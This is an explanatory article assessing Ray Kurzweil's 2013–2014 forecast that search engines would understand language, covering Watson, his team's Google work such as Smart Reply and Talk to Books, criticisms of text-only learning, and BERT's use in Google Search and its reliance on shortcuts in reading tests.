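# Ray Kurzweil's 2013–2014 forecast that search engines would understand language

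## What Kurzweil predicted, and for when

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist. He wrote the first software to read print aloud for blind people, and later became better known for books such as *The Singularity Is Near*, about where accelerating technology will take humanity. In late 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering to work on natural language understanding, which means getting a computer to work out what ordinary language means, beyond which words it contains. Over the following year and a half he told interviewers and audiences that search engines would soon read web pages and books for their meaning, and that people would be able to ask them long, complicated questions. In February 2014 he said this would take five to eight years, and in March he said five to ten.

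### Search engines in 2013

Search engines of the time worked mainly by keyword search, which matched the words of a query, and their synonyms, to words in documents. Steven Baker, a Google engineer whom eWeek quoted in January 2010, said that synonyms affected 70 percent of searches across more than 100 languages, and that Google's systems analysed petabytes of web pages and past searches to learn what a word could mean in different contexts.

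A word match usually turns up far more pages than anyone can read, so the engine also has to rank them. Google's original method, PageRank, ranked a page by the number and standing of the pages that linked to it. Lucidworks' *Search Is The New Killer App*, a software vendor's short history of the field, credits PageRank with making Google the default search engine. Links are good evidence that people value a page, but they give no evidence of what the page claims.

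In May 2012 Google added the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places, things and concepts and the relations between them. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* put its size at launch at more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts. The announcement's main example was the query "taj mahal", which a keyword engine treated as two words. The Knowledge Graph had separate entries for the monument and the musician, so Google could let the user choose between them. Marie Curie's entry was linked to her husband and to a child who, like both parents, won a Nobel Prize. Such a database works well for questions about a birth date or a population, but it cannot help with what a magazine article argues, because it does not contain the argument.

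Google was already describing its search engine in terms of meaning before Kurzweil gave any dates. In September 2013 Amit Singhal, Google's senior vice president in charge of search, told reporters about Hummingbird, an overhaul of the search algorithm launched about a month earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google algorithm manages complex queries*, Hummingbird affected 90 percent of searches worldwide, and Google built it because longer queries require matching concepts as well as words. PBS's *Hummingbird trumps Caffeine* (2013) likewise reported that it would help most with complex questions. Since Google was already making such claims in 2013, Kurzweil must have meant something more when he predicted in 2014 that search would "understand", and a later claim by Google that it does is not enough to fulfill the prediction. His view of a machine built by IBM is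 the clearest guide to what he meant.

### Why Watson persuaded him

Watson, IBM's question-answering system, won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The show's clues rely on puns and allusions, so the win impressed people who would not have been impressed by a trivia database. Kurzweil (2014), in his TED talk that March, *Get ready for hybrid thinking*, cited a clue about a long, tiresome speech delivered by a frothy pie topping. Watson answered "What is a meringue harangue?" and neither human champion got it. Watson's final score was higher than theirs combined.

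Kurzweil cared more about where Watson's knowledge had come from. He told the website Big Think that Watson "just read Wikipedia and other encyclopedias", some 200 million pages of ordinary prose, rather than having people type in each fact. (In another interview he attributed all 200 million pages to Wikipedia.) He argued that a computer understands any single page less well than a person does, but makes up for this by reading 200 million pages, which no person could do. He also expected computers' comprehension to improve. By this argument, a search engine that reads could be useful long before computers read as well as people.

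The argument is sound within limits, but *Jeopardy!* is an easy test of it. The answers are short, and encyclopedias repeat the facts behind them many times in different words, so a system that reads poorly gets many chances to find each one. If an answer appears on only one page, in an awkward sentence, the system has one chance, and more text helps little. Watson's win was also little evidence of which technique would develop the idea further, since, as Fortune points out, Watson used no deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

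Kurzweil gave differing accounts of how much Watson understood. In an interview with the Observer in February 2014, he said that it was "doing a sort of pattern matching" and missed the implications of what it read. At TED a month later, he called the meringue clue a "sophisticated example of computers actually understanding human language". Both statements are defensible if understanding comes in degrees, but they lead to very different readings of the forecast. If Watson already understood language in 2011, Kurzweil was mostly predicting that search engines would do for the whole web what IBM had done for some encyclopedias, but if Watson only matched patterns, search engines needed an ability that no machine had yet shown.

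The Observer interview has the best statement of the stricter standard. Kurzweil's example, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google*, is the sentence "John sold his red Volvo to Mary". He says Watson does not understand that this involves a transaction and that ownership has passed from John to Mary. A human reader knows at once that Mary now has the car, though the sentence does not say so.

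Keyword search can't reliably answer the question of who owns the red Volvo. The query shares "red" and "Volvo" with the sentence, so the engine may well find the right page, but the match doesn't show whether the owner is Mary or John. A page saying that Mary sold her red Volvo to John would match just as well and have the opposite answer. The example is a much better yardstick than the word "understanding", because anyone can test a search engine from outside by asking it the question. One such question proves little, since a guess between two names is right half the time.

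### The statements and their dates

Kurzweil's first public descriptions of the work included no timetable. In January 2013, a few weeks into the job, he said in *Futurist Ray Kurzweil on Google, reverse engineering the brain and more* (2013) that search would be more powerful if it "actually read and understood, at least on some level", the billions of pages on the web and in books. He also wanted it to get to know the user's concerns. The qualifier "at least on some level" fits the Watson argument. That April, *Deep learning* (2013) described the plan he had taken to Google's chief executive, Larry Page, the previous July, before a job came up. He wanted to start a company to build a computer that could understand language and then make inferences and decisions on its own, a more ambitious goal than a better search engine.

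Kurzweil first gave a date in early February 2014, in an interview for CIO Journal, a section of the Wall Street Journal. He expected advances in search to be noticeable within five to eight years. Rosenbush reported in *Google’s Ray Kurzweil Envisions New Era of Search* that Kurzweil expected search engines to be able to understand documents and answer complex questions. A question "might be a whole paragraph", Kurzweil said, and the engine might start a dialogue "to find out what you need". People could also assign it research projects, and it would continuously scan for relevant information.

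"Noticeable" is Rosenbush's paraphrase, and it is an easy standard to meet. An engine that handled one long question in ten better than before would have met it, even if it did so only in English or only for users who had signed up for a trial. Kurzweil gave no success rate or share of queries. He also gave a single date for several abilities, which lets a defender of the forecast point to whichever arrived first. On this wording, it would be hard to call him wrong in 2022 unless search had hardly changed in eight years.

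In an Observer interview later that month, Kurzweil described a larger ambition. He wanted Google's computers to read everything on the web "and every page of every book", and then to hold an intelligent dialogue with the user. He spoke of tens of billions of pages, compared with Watson's 200 million. He set no deadline in the passages about search that Search Engine Land quotes.

At TED in March, Kurzweil said that "five to 10 years from now" search engines would be based on more than combinations of words and links. They would be "reading for understanding the billions of pages on the web and in books". This prediction is more demanding than the one in CIO Journal, because a noticeable advance could be a minor part of a product, while here understanding becomes part of the basis of search. Since he said "not just" words and links, an engine that still used both would satisfy the prediction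 if it also read the text for understanding.

Counted from the months in which he spoke, Kurzweil's February forecast window (the span between the earliest and latest dates a prediction allows) runs from February 2019 to February 2022, and his March window runs from March 2019 to March 2024. Five years is the earliest date in both, so search engines that still could not read in the spring of 2019 would not have refuted him. The two forecasts are easy to reconcile because the weaker claim has the earlier deadline, as one would expect if he thought the first signs would come a couple of years before the full ability. But an ability that first reached the public in 2023 would be in time for the March forecast, made at TED, and a year late for the February one.

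It is more natural to read both ranges as having an earliest and a latest date, so a much earlier arrival would also count as a miss and suggest that Kurzweil had been too cautious. "Within five to eight years" could also mean "no later than eight", which would make any arrival before 2019 a success too, but then there would be no reason to mention five.

Kurzweil did not always repeat the dates when he returned to the subject. In June 2014 he said in *Meet Google’s futurist-in-chief* (2014) that current search was "not fully modeling the ideas you have when you write", and that users would one day give their search engine complex tasks and deal with it as they would with a person. The following May, in Big Think's *can you read 100 million web pages in a few seconds* (2015), he said of Watson that "its ability to read each page is going to increase", but he did not say how fast. Neither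 remark is precise enough to test or changes the time windows of his forecast.

### The separate date of 2029

Kurzweil made another prediction about language, which is easily confused with the five-to-eight-year forecast. He expected computers to reach human level in 2029. Devlin (2014), in *Search engines will be able to flirt with users by 2029*, reported him as saying that in 15 years computers would be capable of an emotional relationship with a person. The headline applied this prediction to search engines. Rosenbush gives the same date for "human-like search abilities", separately from the five-to-eight-year forecast.

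Kurzweil told Big Think that he was "not actually predicting" a match for human intelligence "until 2029", but that computers could already do things people could not. His forecast for 2019 to 2024 required much less of them. He said a computer's reading could be "very mediocre compared to human" and still be useful when applied to hundreds of millions of pages. A search engine that sometimes misreads a page therefore does not refute the earlier forecast, and one that reads passably well does not confirm the forecast for 2029.

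Even the later date was bold compared with an earlier forecast from Google. In 2004 Craig Silverstein, then Google's technology director, predicted that it would take 200 to 300 years to build a computer as good as a reference librarian, and he thought 300 more likely. Language Log, a blog by linguists, reprinted the interview with some amusement. Such a computer would know as much about the world and the user as a human librarian does, so Silverstein's forecast is best compared with Kurzweil's date of 2029, which is at least 175 years earlier.

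### Five abilities to test

In 2013 and 2014, Kurzweil described five abilities that can be assessed separately. Google already had rudimentary forms of nearly all of them when he gave his dates, so the test is how far search advanced beyond what it could do then.

| Ability | When Kurzweil expected it | Nearest thing Google had by early 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents for meaning | Noticeable in 2019–2022; part of the basis of search in 2019–2024 | Knowledge Graph and Hummingbird |
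| Answering paragraph-long questions | Noticeable in 2019–2022 | Hummingbird, for longer queries |
| Holding a dialogue to find out what the user needs | Noticeable in 2019–2022 | Simple follow-up questions |
| Running standing research tasks | Noticeable in 2019–2022 | Reminders set for a time or place |
| Offering information unasked | 2019–2024, from the context | Google Now |

Only the first prediction has a date in the same sentence, in the TED talk. The dates for the next three come from the general remark in CIO Journal about advances. The date for unrequested information is inferred from the order of the TED talk. Kurzweil described it immediately after the five-to-ten-year forecast, beginning with "So", and before turning to what would happen in twenty years. This is decent evidence that he meant the same period, though weaker than a stated date.

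A paragraph-long question tests whether a search engine understands language only if the answer depends on the whole paragraph. An engine can accept 80 words, ignore 74 of them and return pages about the other six. When the user adds a condition in the fourth sentence, the answer has to change accordingly.

Kurzweil was describing a search engine that asks its own questions when a request is unclear. Google's *A multi-screen and conversational search experience* (2013) previewed an exchange in which the user asks about the weekend weather in Santa Cruz and then says "how far is it from here?", and Google has to work out what "it" refers to. Search Engine Land gives a similar pair of questions, about Barack Obama's age and height, and calls this dialogue, "albeit in a limited fashion". In both examples, the user asks the questions and already knows what to ask.

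The last two abilities both require the engine to keep working after the user has left. In a standing research task, the user has said what to look for, and the engine must judge whether each new document is relevant. Google's 2013 reminders also waited for an event, but that event was a time of day or the user's arrival at a shop, which a computer can detect without reading anything.

Offering information unasked goes a step further, because the user never sets the task. Google Now, the company's phone assistant, could already warn people that they were about to miss the last train home. The Knowledge Graph also anticipated some queries. Google said that the facts it displayed about Tom Cruise answered 37 percent of the next queries people made about him, and it chose those facts by studying what other users had searched for. That method would not work in Kurzweil's example at TED. A woman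 called Mary has worried aloud that her glutathione supplement is not getting past the blood-brain barrier. A month later, while she is out walking, Google tells her about a new way to take it and offers a summary of the research, which came out 13 seconds ago.

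## Kurzweil's own project at Google, 2012 to 2018

Kurzweil went to Google to build the kind of language-understanding software he was forecasting. In April 2013 he told Forbes how he planned to do it. Over the next five years his team published a rather different method, which Google used in Gmail and in an experimental search tool for books.

### The plan of April 2013

Kurzweil had worked for years on speech recognition, where the right answer is simply a transcript of what the person said. Engineers can collect a million recordings with their transcripts and train a program on them. The right answer is much harder to define for the meaning of a sentence. Kurzweil therefore wanted to start by devising a notation for meaning, which he called "graphical", and to treat understanding as translation into that notation. He gave Forbes no sample, but a diagram of the sentence about John's Volvo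 might show a sale, with lines running to the seller, the buyer and the car. He conceded that the notation might miss some subtleties, but said that programs of the time captured no meaning at all.

The next step was to build a database of sentences, each paired with its correct translation. Sentences are easy to find, since Wikipedia alone has millions of pages, but the translations are harder to get, and Kurzweil said only that he had a way in mind to build them up. A deep learning algorithm would then learn from the pairs until it could translate new sentences, including those in users' questions and in the web pages that appear every minute. He also planned to link the results to the Knowledge Graph, which by then had 700 million entries. His team would help enlarge it, because it did not yet cover all the relationships a sentence can express.

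An explicit notation is useful for search because, once a program has identified a sale, one rule (after a sale, the buyer owns the goods) is enough to answer a question about ownership. If the answer is wrong, an engineer can look at the diagram to see why. But people have to design the notation before any learning starts, and a search engine can't use a distinction that the notation has no symbol for. Kurzweil knew of a similar danger and told Forbes that writing down common-sense knowledge by hand had turned out to be "very brittle". His plan left the translating to a machine, but people would still have had to design the notation it translated into.

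The learning algorithm was to be hierarchical, and at TED in 2014 Kurzweil named one such technique, the hierarchical hidden Markov model. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, a sequence that people can't observe, such as the grammatical roles of the words in a sentence, produces a sequence that they can, such as the words themselves. The model uses the probability that each role follows the one before it and the probability that each role produces a given word. In "they fish", for example, "fish" could be a verb or a noun. Suppose that 60 percent of pronouns precede a verb and 5 percent precede a noun, and that "fish" accounts for 0.1 percent of verbs and 0.2 percent of nouns. Multiplying the two probabilities for each role gives 0.0006 for the verb and 0.0001 for the noun, so the verb is six times as likely, even though "fish" makes up a larger share of nouns than of verbs.

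In the hierarchical version, a hidden state can produce a whole sequence using its own smaller model. A state for a sentence might call on a state for its subject, which calls on others for the individual words. This fit Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a hierarchy of modules that recognise increasingly abstract patterns. Kurzweil (2013) wrote in The Futurist that the neocortex lets people build "ideas that are ever more complex".

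### Reply suggestions in Gmail

Google already had a feature called Smart Reply, which suggested short answers to emails that users could send with one tap. Kurzweil did not invent it or co-write the 2016 paper *Smart Reply*, in which Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported that the feature assisted with 10 percent of all mobile responses in Inbox by Gmail, one of Google's email apps. Their system processed emails and possible replies word by word, which took a lot of computing.

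Kurzweil's team built a faster replacement. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes the design, and *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) presented it to the public. Kurzweil is listed last of nine authors on the first paper. Last place on a computing paper often goes to the head of the group, so we can't tell from it how much of the design was his. But the paper cites his book *How to Create a Mind* as the model for the design's hierarchical structure, so his ideas did influence it.

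The new system chooses each reply from a fixed set of common messages. It breaks an email into short runs of words, or n-grams, and looks up a learned list of 320 numbers for each one. It adds these lists together and passes the sum through three neural network layers to produce a vector, a list of numbers that represents the whole email. Another network has already produced a vector for every reply in the set. To score a reply, the system multiplies its vector and the email's number by number and adds up the products.

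The model was trained on about 300 million real pairs of emails and replies. For each email in a batch of 50, it had to score the true reply above the 49 replies to the other emails. The scores were converted into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. With only three candidates and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the first would get a probability of about 84 percent. Training then adjusted the model to raise the probability of the true reply.

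This removed the hardest step of the 2013 plan, because nobody had to write down what any email meant. People had already answered their emails, and an answer is indirect evidence of what the email meant. For example, "Yes, I'll be there" is an unlikely reply to a question about a printer.

In a test with 100 candidate replies, the best version ranked the true one first 52 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. In Gmail, an earlier version got only 67 percent as many clicks as the old system, partly because it preferred specific answers. For example, a model of this kind answered "Did you manage to print the document?" with "It's printed." When the team favoured common phrases such as "Yes, I did", clicks rose to 88 percent of the old level. Both answers show the same grasp of the question, so clicks are an imperfect measure of understanding. Users clicked on the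 final system's suggestions 4 percent more often than on the old system's, and the final system took about a hundredth of the time to run.

Henderson and colleagues also argue against the sort of notation Kurzweil had planned four years earlier. They write that hand-made representations of meaning impose needless constraints, and that a system "shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses". Their system kept some of the hierarchy in Kurzweil's theory. One level of networks judged a reply from the body of the email or the subject line alone, and another level combined their results. This was modest compared with the hierarchy in the theory, which, in Strope and Kurzweil's account, runs from letters through sentences and books to libraries. The system used neither hidden Markov models nor the Knowledge Graph.

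In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil prefers machine learning to hand-written rules because rule-based systems run into a "complexity ceiling", where correcting one mistake tends to cause others elsewhere. A set of *n* rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, each of which could go wrong, so ten rules give 1,023. He credits many-layered neural networks with "all the most spectacular advances" of recent years. His criticism of rules applies only in part to his 2013 plan, since a machine was to learn the translations, but it does apply to any hand-written rules for drawing conclusions from the notation.

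### How sentence vectors work

The team then used a similar approach to build a general-purpose tool. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that turns any English sentence into a sentence vector of 512 numbers. Kurzweil is again listed last, among 13 authors. Google let anyone download the program.

A sentence vector is a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training adjusts all the numbers together until sentences with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number. Cer and colleagues measured similarity as 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between two arrows in radians. Arrows that point in the same direction score 1, arrows at right angles score 0.5, and arrows that point in opposite directions score 0.

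The encoder learned from several tasks at once. It predicted the sentences around a given sentence in ordinary text and matched remarks in conversations with their replies. It also learned from pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Most of the text came from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums.

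Cer and colleagues offered two versions. The more accurate one used a transformer, a type of neural network that works out each word's role from all the other words and their order. The other, which needed less computation, averaged the vectors of single words and neighbouring pairs of words, then passed the average through further layers. On a standard set of sentence pairs, similarity scores had a correlation with human judgments of 0.78 for the transformer version and 0.72 for the averaging version.

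The vectors were also useful for tasks the encoder had not been trained on. Cer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable phrases in film reviews. With the transformer's vectors and only 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier was right 84.9 percent of the time. The best classifier without pretrained vectors reached 68 percent with 1,000 examples and needed all 67,349 to reach 84.9 percent. This is good evidence that the vectors captured part of the phrases' meaning in a form that other tasks could use.

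The transformer's vectors alone gave 92.5 percent accuracy in sorting questions by the type of answer they called for. A network that learned directly from the words of a few thousand training questions reached 95.8 percent. Squeezing a question into 512 numbers apparently lost some of the detail this task needed. That loss matters for search, where an engine has to identify what type of answer a question calls for.

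The planned notation would have had separate places for the buyer and the seller, which a sentence vector lacks. An encoder that only averaged single words would produce the same vector if John and Mary swapped places. Pairs of words preserve some of the order, and Henderson and colleagues found in early experiments that a sum of n-grams kept enough of it for another network to reconstruct a sentence with little doubt about each word. But the two versions of the sale would probably still have similar vectors, since they are otherwise nearly identical, and a search by similarity could easily return the wrong one.

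### Talk to Books

In April 2018 Kurzweil returned to TED to present Talk to Books, a public experiment that searched books with sentence vectors. It came closer than the team's other published work to the search engine he had predicted. Google AI's *Talk to Books* (2018) lists him among the experiment's 13 builders.

*Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* (Kurzweil and Bernstein, 2018) describes how Talk to Books worked. The user typed a question or a statement, and the tool compared it with every sentence in more than 100,000 books, "with no dependence on keyword matching". It then showed the best responses with some surrounding text. Its model had learned from a billion pairs of sentences resembling conversation, so it selected sentences that a person might plausibly say next. These are often answers, but may also be jokes, related thoughts or other questions.

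The results varied accordingly. For "What should I have for dinner?", the World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* found a passage from *101 Top Foodie Sex Tips* near the top. The article reports that Kurzweil recommended the tool for "exploring ideas" and did not intend it to replace keyword search. Kurzweil and Bernstein acknowledged that it judged each sentence by itself, so it could take one out of context, and that it ignored how well known a book was.

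The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked Talk to Books where Harry Potter met Hermione Granger, and described the result in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI* (2019). It returned 20 passages. None came from the first Harry Potter novel, in which the two meet, and none contained the answer. The result is hard to interpret because if the novel was not among the 100,000 books, even a perfect reader might not have been able to find the answer.

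Their question about Judas is free of this problem, because they asked it three times and changed only the wording.

| Question | Answers out of 20 that identified Judas |
|---|---|
| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver? | 6 |
| Who betrayed his teacher for 30 coins? | 2 |
| Who sold out his teacher for 30 coins? | 0 |

The first result shows that the books contained the answer. A person who knows the story would recognise it in all three versions, but the tool no longer found it after two small changes to the wording. The top answer to the second version was "It is not known who Jingwan’s teacher was." Even the original wording returned more passages about Micah, a minor figure in the Book of Judges, than about Judas.

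This is only one question, chosen by critics, but the result is awkward for a tool whose selling point was that it didn't depend on keywords. A year earlier, Strope and Kurzweil had written that their email system could find apt replies that shared no keywords, or even synonyms, with the message. Both observations can be true, because emails often contain one of a few familiar questions and the system chose among common replies, while Talk to Books had to find one story among all the sentences in a library.

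Marcus and Davis also asked Talk to Books for the seven Horcruxes, the magical objects in which Harry Potter's enemy hides parts of his soul. It returned no list, perhaps because no book in its collection named them all in one place. A reader would collect the names from different pages, but Talk to Books could only return existing passages, so better vectors would not have fixed this.

Google closed Talk to Books in June 2023. Google Research's *How It Works* calls it a demonstration of research rather than "a finely polished tool" and directs visitors to Bard, the company's chatbot. According to a statement quoted in Neowin's *Google just added Talk to Books to its ever growing product graveyard*, the language models tested in the experiment went on to support features in Google Shopping, Maps, Gmail, Hangouts and other products. The statement did not name Google's main search engine. Talk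 to Books is therefore weak evidence for the forecast. It also came out before either forecast window opened and covered a tiny fraction of the books that Kurzweil wanted search engines to read.

### Whether text is enough

Some researchers thought the project had a deeper flaw. One was Boris Katz of MIT, who in the 1980s had developed START, a system that answered questions in ordinary English. *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019) reports that ideas from START helped Watson to win *Jeopardy!* In January 2013, MIT Technology Review asked Katz about Kurzweil's plan to combine a simple model of the brain with huge amounts of computing power and data. *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail* (moon_unit2, 2013), a short summary on the website Slashdot, reports his objection that human intelligence rests on a lifetime of experiencing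 the world, which processing raw information can't replace.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller developed this kind of objection in detail in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the words, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone cannot learn that relation. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to two people exchanging messages. It learns the patterns well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

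Kurzweil's argument from Watson, that quantity can make up for weak reading, does not answer Bender and Koller's claim that no quantity of text contains the missing relation, but it does cast doubt on the practical lesson of their story. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas large language models, which learn mainly from text, now routinely give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both.

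Katz was right, however, that experience contributes something that text conveys poorly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that do not depend on the senses, such as how pleasant a word is, less close on sensory features, and least close on features connected with bodily movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. Even so, models can do much more without experience than the octopus story suggests.

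The forecast was about search, which needs less than Katz had in mind. People with experience of the world wrote the books and web pages, and a search engine can pass on what they know without having that experience. To do so, it has to recognise when a question and a passage are about the same thing, even if they use different words. Talk to Books failed at this in the Judas test. The words "sold out" and "betrayed" appear in similar contexts in many texts, so a program could learn the connection from reading alone if it made better use of what it read.

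## BERT and its successors in Google Search, 2019 to 2022

In 2018, the year Talk to Books appeared, another team at Google released a language model that learned more from ordinary text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. Google began using the model in its main search engine in October 2019, about eight months after Kurzweil's first forecast window opened.

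### How BERT learns

BERT is a transformer, like the more accurate version of the sentence encoder that Kurzweil's team had built. It is first trained to fill in blanks. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked 15 percent of the words at random (strictly tokens, since the program splits rare words into pieces), and trained the network to predict them from the rest. With "my dog is hairy", for example, it might have to predict "hairy". Usually a blank replaced the chosen word, but one time in ten the researchers put in a random word, which could give "my dog is apple", and one time in ten they left the word unchanged. Because the random words weren't marked, the network had to use context to predict what would fit in every position.

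Some earlier models read only from left to right. In "He sat on the bank and fished", such a model reaches "bank" before "fished", which shows that the bank is beside water. When Devlin and colleagues trained a version of BERT that used only the words to the left of each word, its score on a reading test fell from 87.9 to 77.8.

At this stage BERT can fill in blanks but can't yet do anything useful for users. Developers then adapt it to a particular task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. For each result in the paper, this training took an hour or less on one of Google's AI processors, because the network had already learned most of what it needed from unlabelled text. BERT did not need the notation for meaning or the translated sentences in Kurzweil's 2013 plan.

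### How BERT ranks passages

Nogueira and Cho (2019) applied BERT to search in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*. A standard word-matching formula called BM25 first collects 1,000 passages that might answer the query. BERT then processes each passage together with the query, as a single piece of text, and estimates the probability that the passage is relevant. The program sorts the passages by that probability.

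During training, the penalty for a relevant passage is −ln *s*, where *s* is the probability of relevance the model gives it. The penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1. For an irrelevant passage, the penalty is −ln(1 − *s*), so lower scores give smaller penalties.

Talk to Books encoded a question and a sentence separately and compared only the resulting vectors. When BERT processes a query and a passage together, each word of the query can affect how BERT represents each word of the passage. This takes more computation because the network has to run again for every passage.

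Nogueira and Cho tested their system on MS MARCO, a public collection of a million real search queries for which people had marked the relevant passages. A system earns 1 point for a query if it ranks a relevant passage first, 1/2 if the first relevant passage comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, with nothing if none is in the top ten. Averaged over all queries and multiplied by 100, the scores were 16.5 for BM25, 28.1 for the best earlier system and 35.8 for BERT. BM25's score is equivalent to always ranking the right passage about sixth, and BERT's to ranking it just above third. BERT overtook the previous best after training on only 100,000 pairs of questions and passages, less than 0.3 percent of the examples available.

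The gain was large, but the test, MS MARCO, pairs questions with short passages, which suited BERT. In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao and Liu (2019) found the model very effective on MS MARCO but less suited to ranking whole web documents for general queries.

### BERT in Google Search

Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was using BERT to rank results. According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, the model would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google also used BERT in about two dozen countries to improve featured snippets, the passages it copies from web pages and shows above the results.

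The announcement's main example was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". Pages about Americans visiting Brazil and pages about Brazilians visiting America both contain "brazil", "traveler", "usa" and "visa". The word "to" shows which country is the destination, but nearly every English page contains "to", so matching it barely helps a keyword engine rank the pages. Google's older system returned pages for US citizens going to Brazil. BERT can use the fact that "brazil" comes before "to" and "usa" after it, and score a page about American visas for Brazilians higher. Kurzweil's sentence about John's red Volvo poses the same difficulty.

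When The Register tried the visa query on the live search engine soon afterwards, it still got results for Americans going to Brazil. Google replied that its before-and-after pictures came from internal evaluations and were "largely illustrative", according to The Register's *Google claims web search will be 10% better for English speakers*. Neither this one failed search nor the one success Google picked is much evidence of how BERT performed on average.

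Some results got worse with BERT. Abril (2019) reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* that a search for "what state is south of Nebraska" had led to a Wikipedia page on Nebraska that covered the bordering states, but with BERT it led to a page about South Nebraska, a community in Florida. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, told Abril that there would be "some wins and some losses". Search Engine Land's *Welcome BERT* describes the one-in-ten figure as the share of searches whose results changed. If that is right, the share that improved was somewhat smaller.

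Google extended BERT to more than 70 languages in December 2019, according to Search Engine Land's *Google* (2020), and in October 2020 it announced that it used BERT in almost every English query. The old ranking was already good for many searches, so BERT did not necessarily change their results. Google also announced that it could now judge individual passages as well as whole pages, which it expected to improve 7 percent of searches. This matters for reading documents because the sentence that answers a question may be deep inside a page about something else.

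Exhibits from the US government's antitrust case against Google show that BERT did not replace the older methods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google got better results by combining DeepRank, its BERT-based ranking model, with traditional signals than by using either alone, and PageRank still contributed to the measure of a page's quality. In the Department's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim described almost every signal other than DeepRank and an older model, RankBrain, as hand-crafted.

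The notes of Nayak's call also describe RankEmbed, a model that turns the query and the page into separate vectors and multiplies them together, much as Kurzweil's team had done with emails and replies. RankEmbed is extremely fast and works well on common queries, but can do poorly on rare ones. The similarity does not establish that Kurzweil's team contributed to RankEmbed.

### Reading tests and shortcuts

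BERT's reputation for reading comprehension rested largely on test scores. In one test, the model received a question and a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and had to mark where the answer began and ended. Devlin and colleagues' best system, a combination of seven models, scored 93.2 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, compared with 91.2 for people. In a harder version, where some passages did not contain an answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people 89.5. These scores were records in 2018 and have since been beaten, but they raised the question, relevant to Kurzweil's forecast, of whether a model can do well on such tests without understanding the text.

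*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that BERT scored well on a test of argument comprehension by relying on statistical cues in the wording. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidates for the unstated step between them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The missing step is either that other search engines don't redirect to Google or that all of them do, and only the first supports the claim. BERT's best run got 77 percent right, three points below the average for untrained people.

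Niven and Kao suspected that the wording revealed the answers. In 64 percent of items, only one of the two candidate answers contained the word "not", and that candidate was correct 61 percent of the time. They then trained BERT on the candidates alone, without the claim or the reason. This left too little information to work out the answer by reasoning, yet BERT's best run still scored 71 percent. They then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the other candidate became correct and words like "not" no longer favoured either answer. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent and its average to 50 percent, the same as guessing. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, had concluded that it could not be solved from the words alone.

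The second experiment is closer to the visa query. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It got 84 percent right on the standard test. They then tested it on sentence pairs written to mislead a model that only checks whether the second sentence reuses words from the first. For example, "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT got every swap of this kind wrong. On the three main groups of misleading pairs it scored 16, 4 and 16 percent, where guessing would give 50.

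The best reply is that the training examples were at fault. The word-reuse shortcut gave the right answer in 2,158 examples in the standard training set and the wrong one in only 261, so training did little to push the model beyond it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like their own, BERT scored about 100 percent on all three groups. To check whether it had merely memorised the new sentence patterns, they repeated the training with some patterns left out. BERT still got every doctor-and-lawyer swap right without having trained on any. But it scored zero on passive sentences when it hadn't trained on them, and did not accept that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies that the tourists supported the authors. BERT could evidently keep track of who did what to whom, but it did so reliably only when its training required it.

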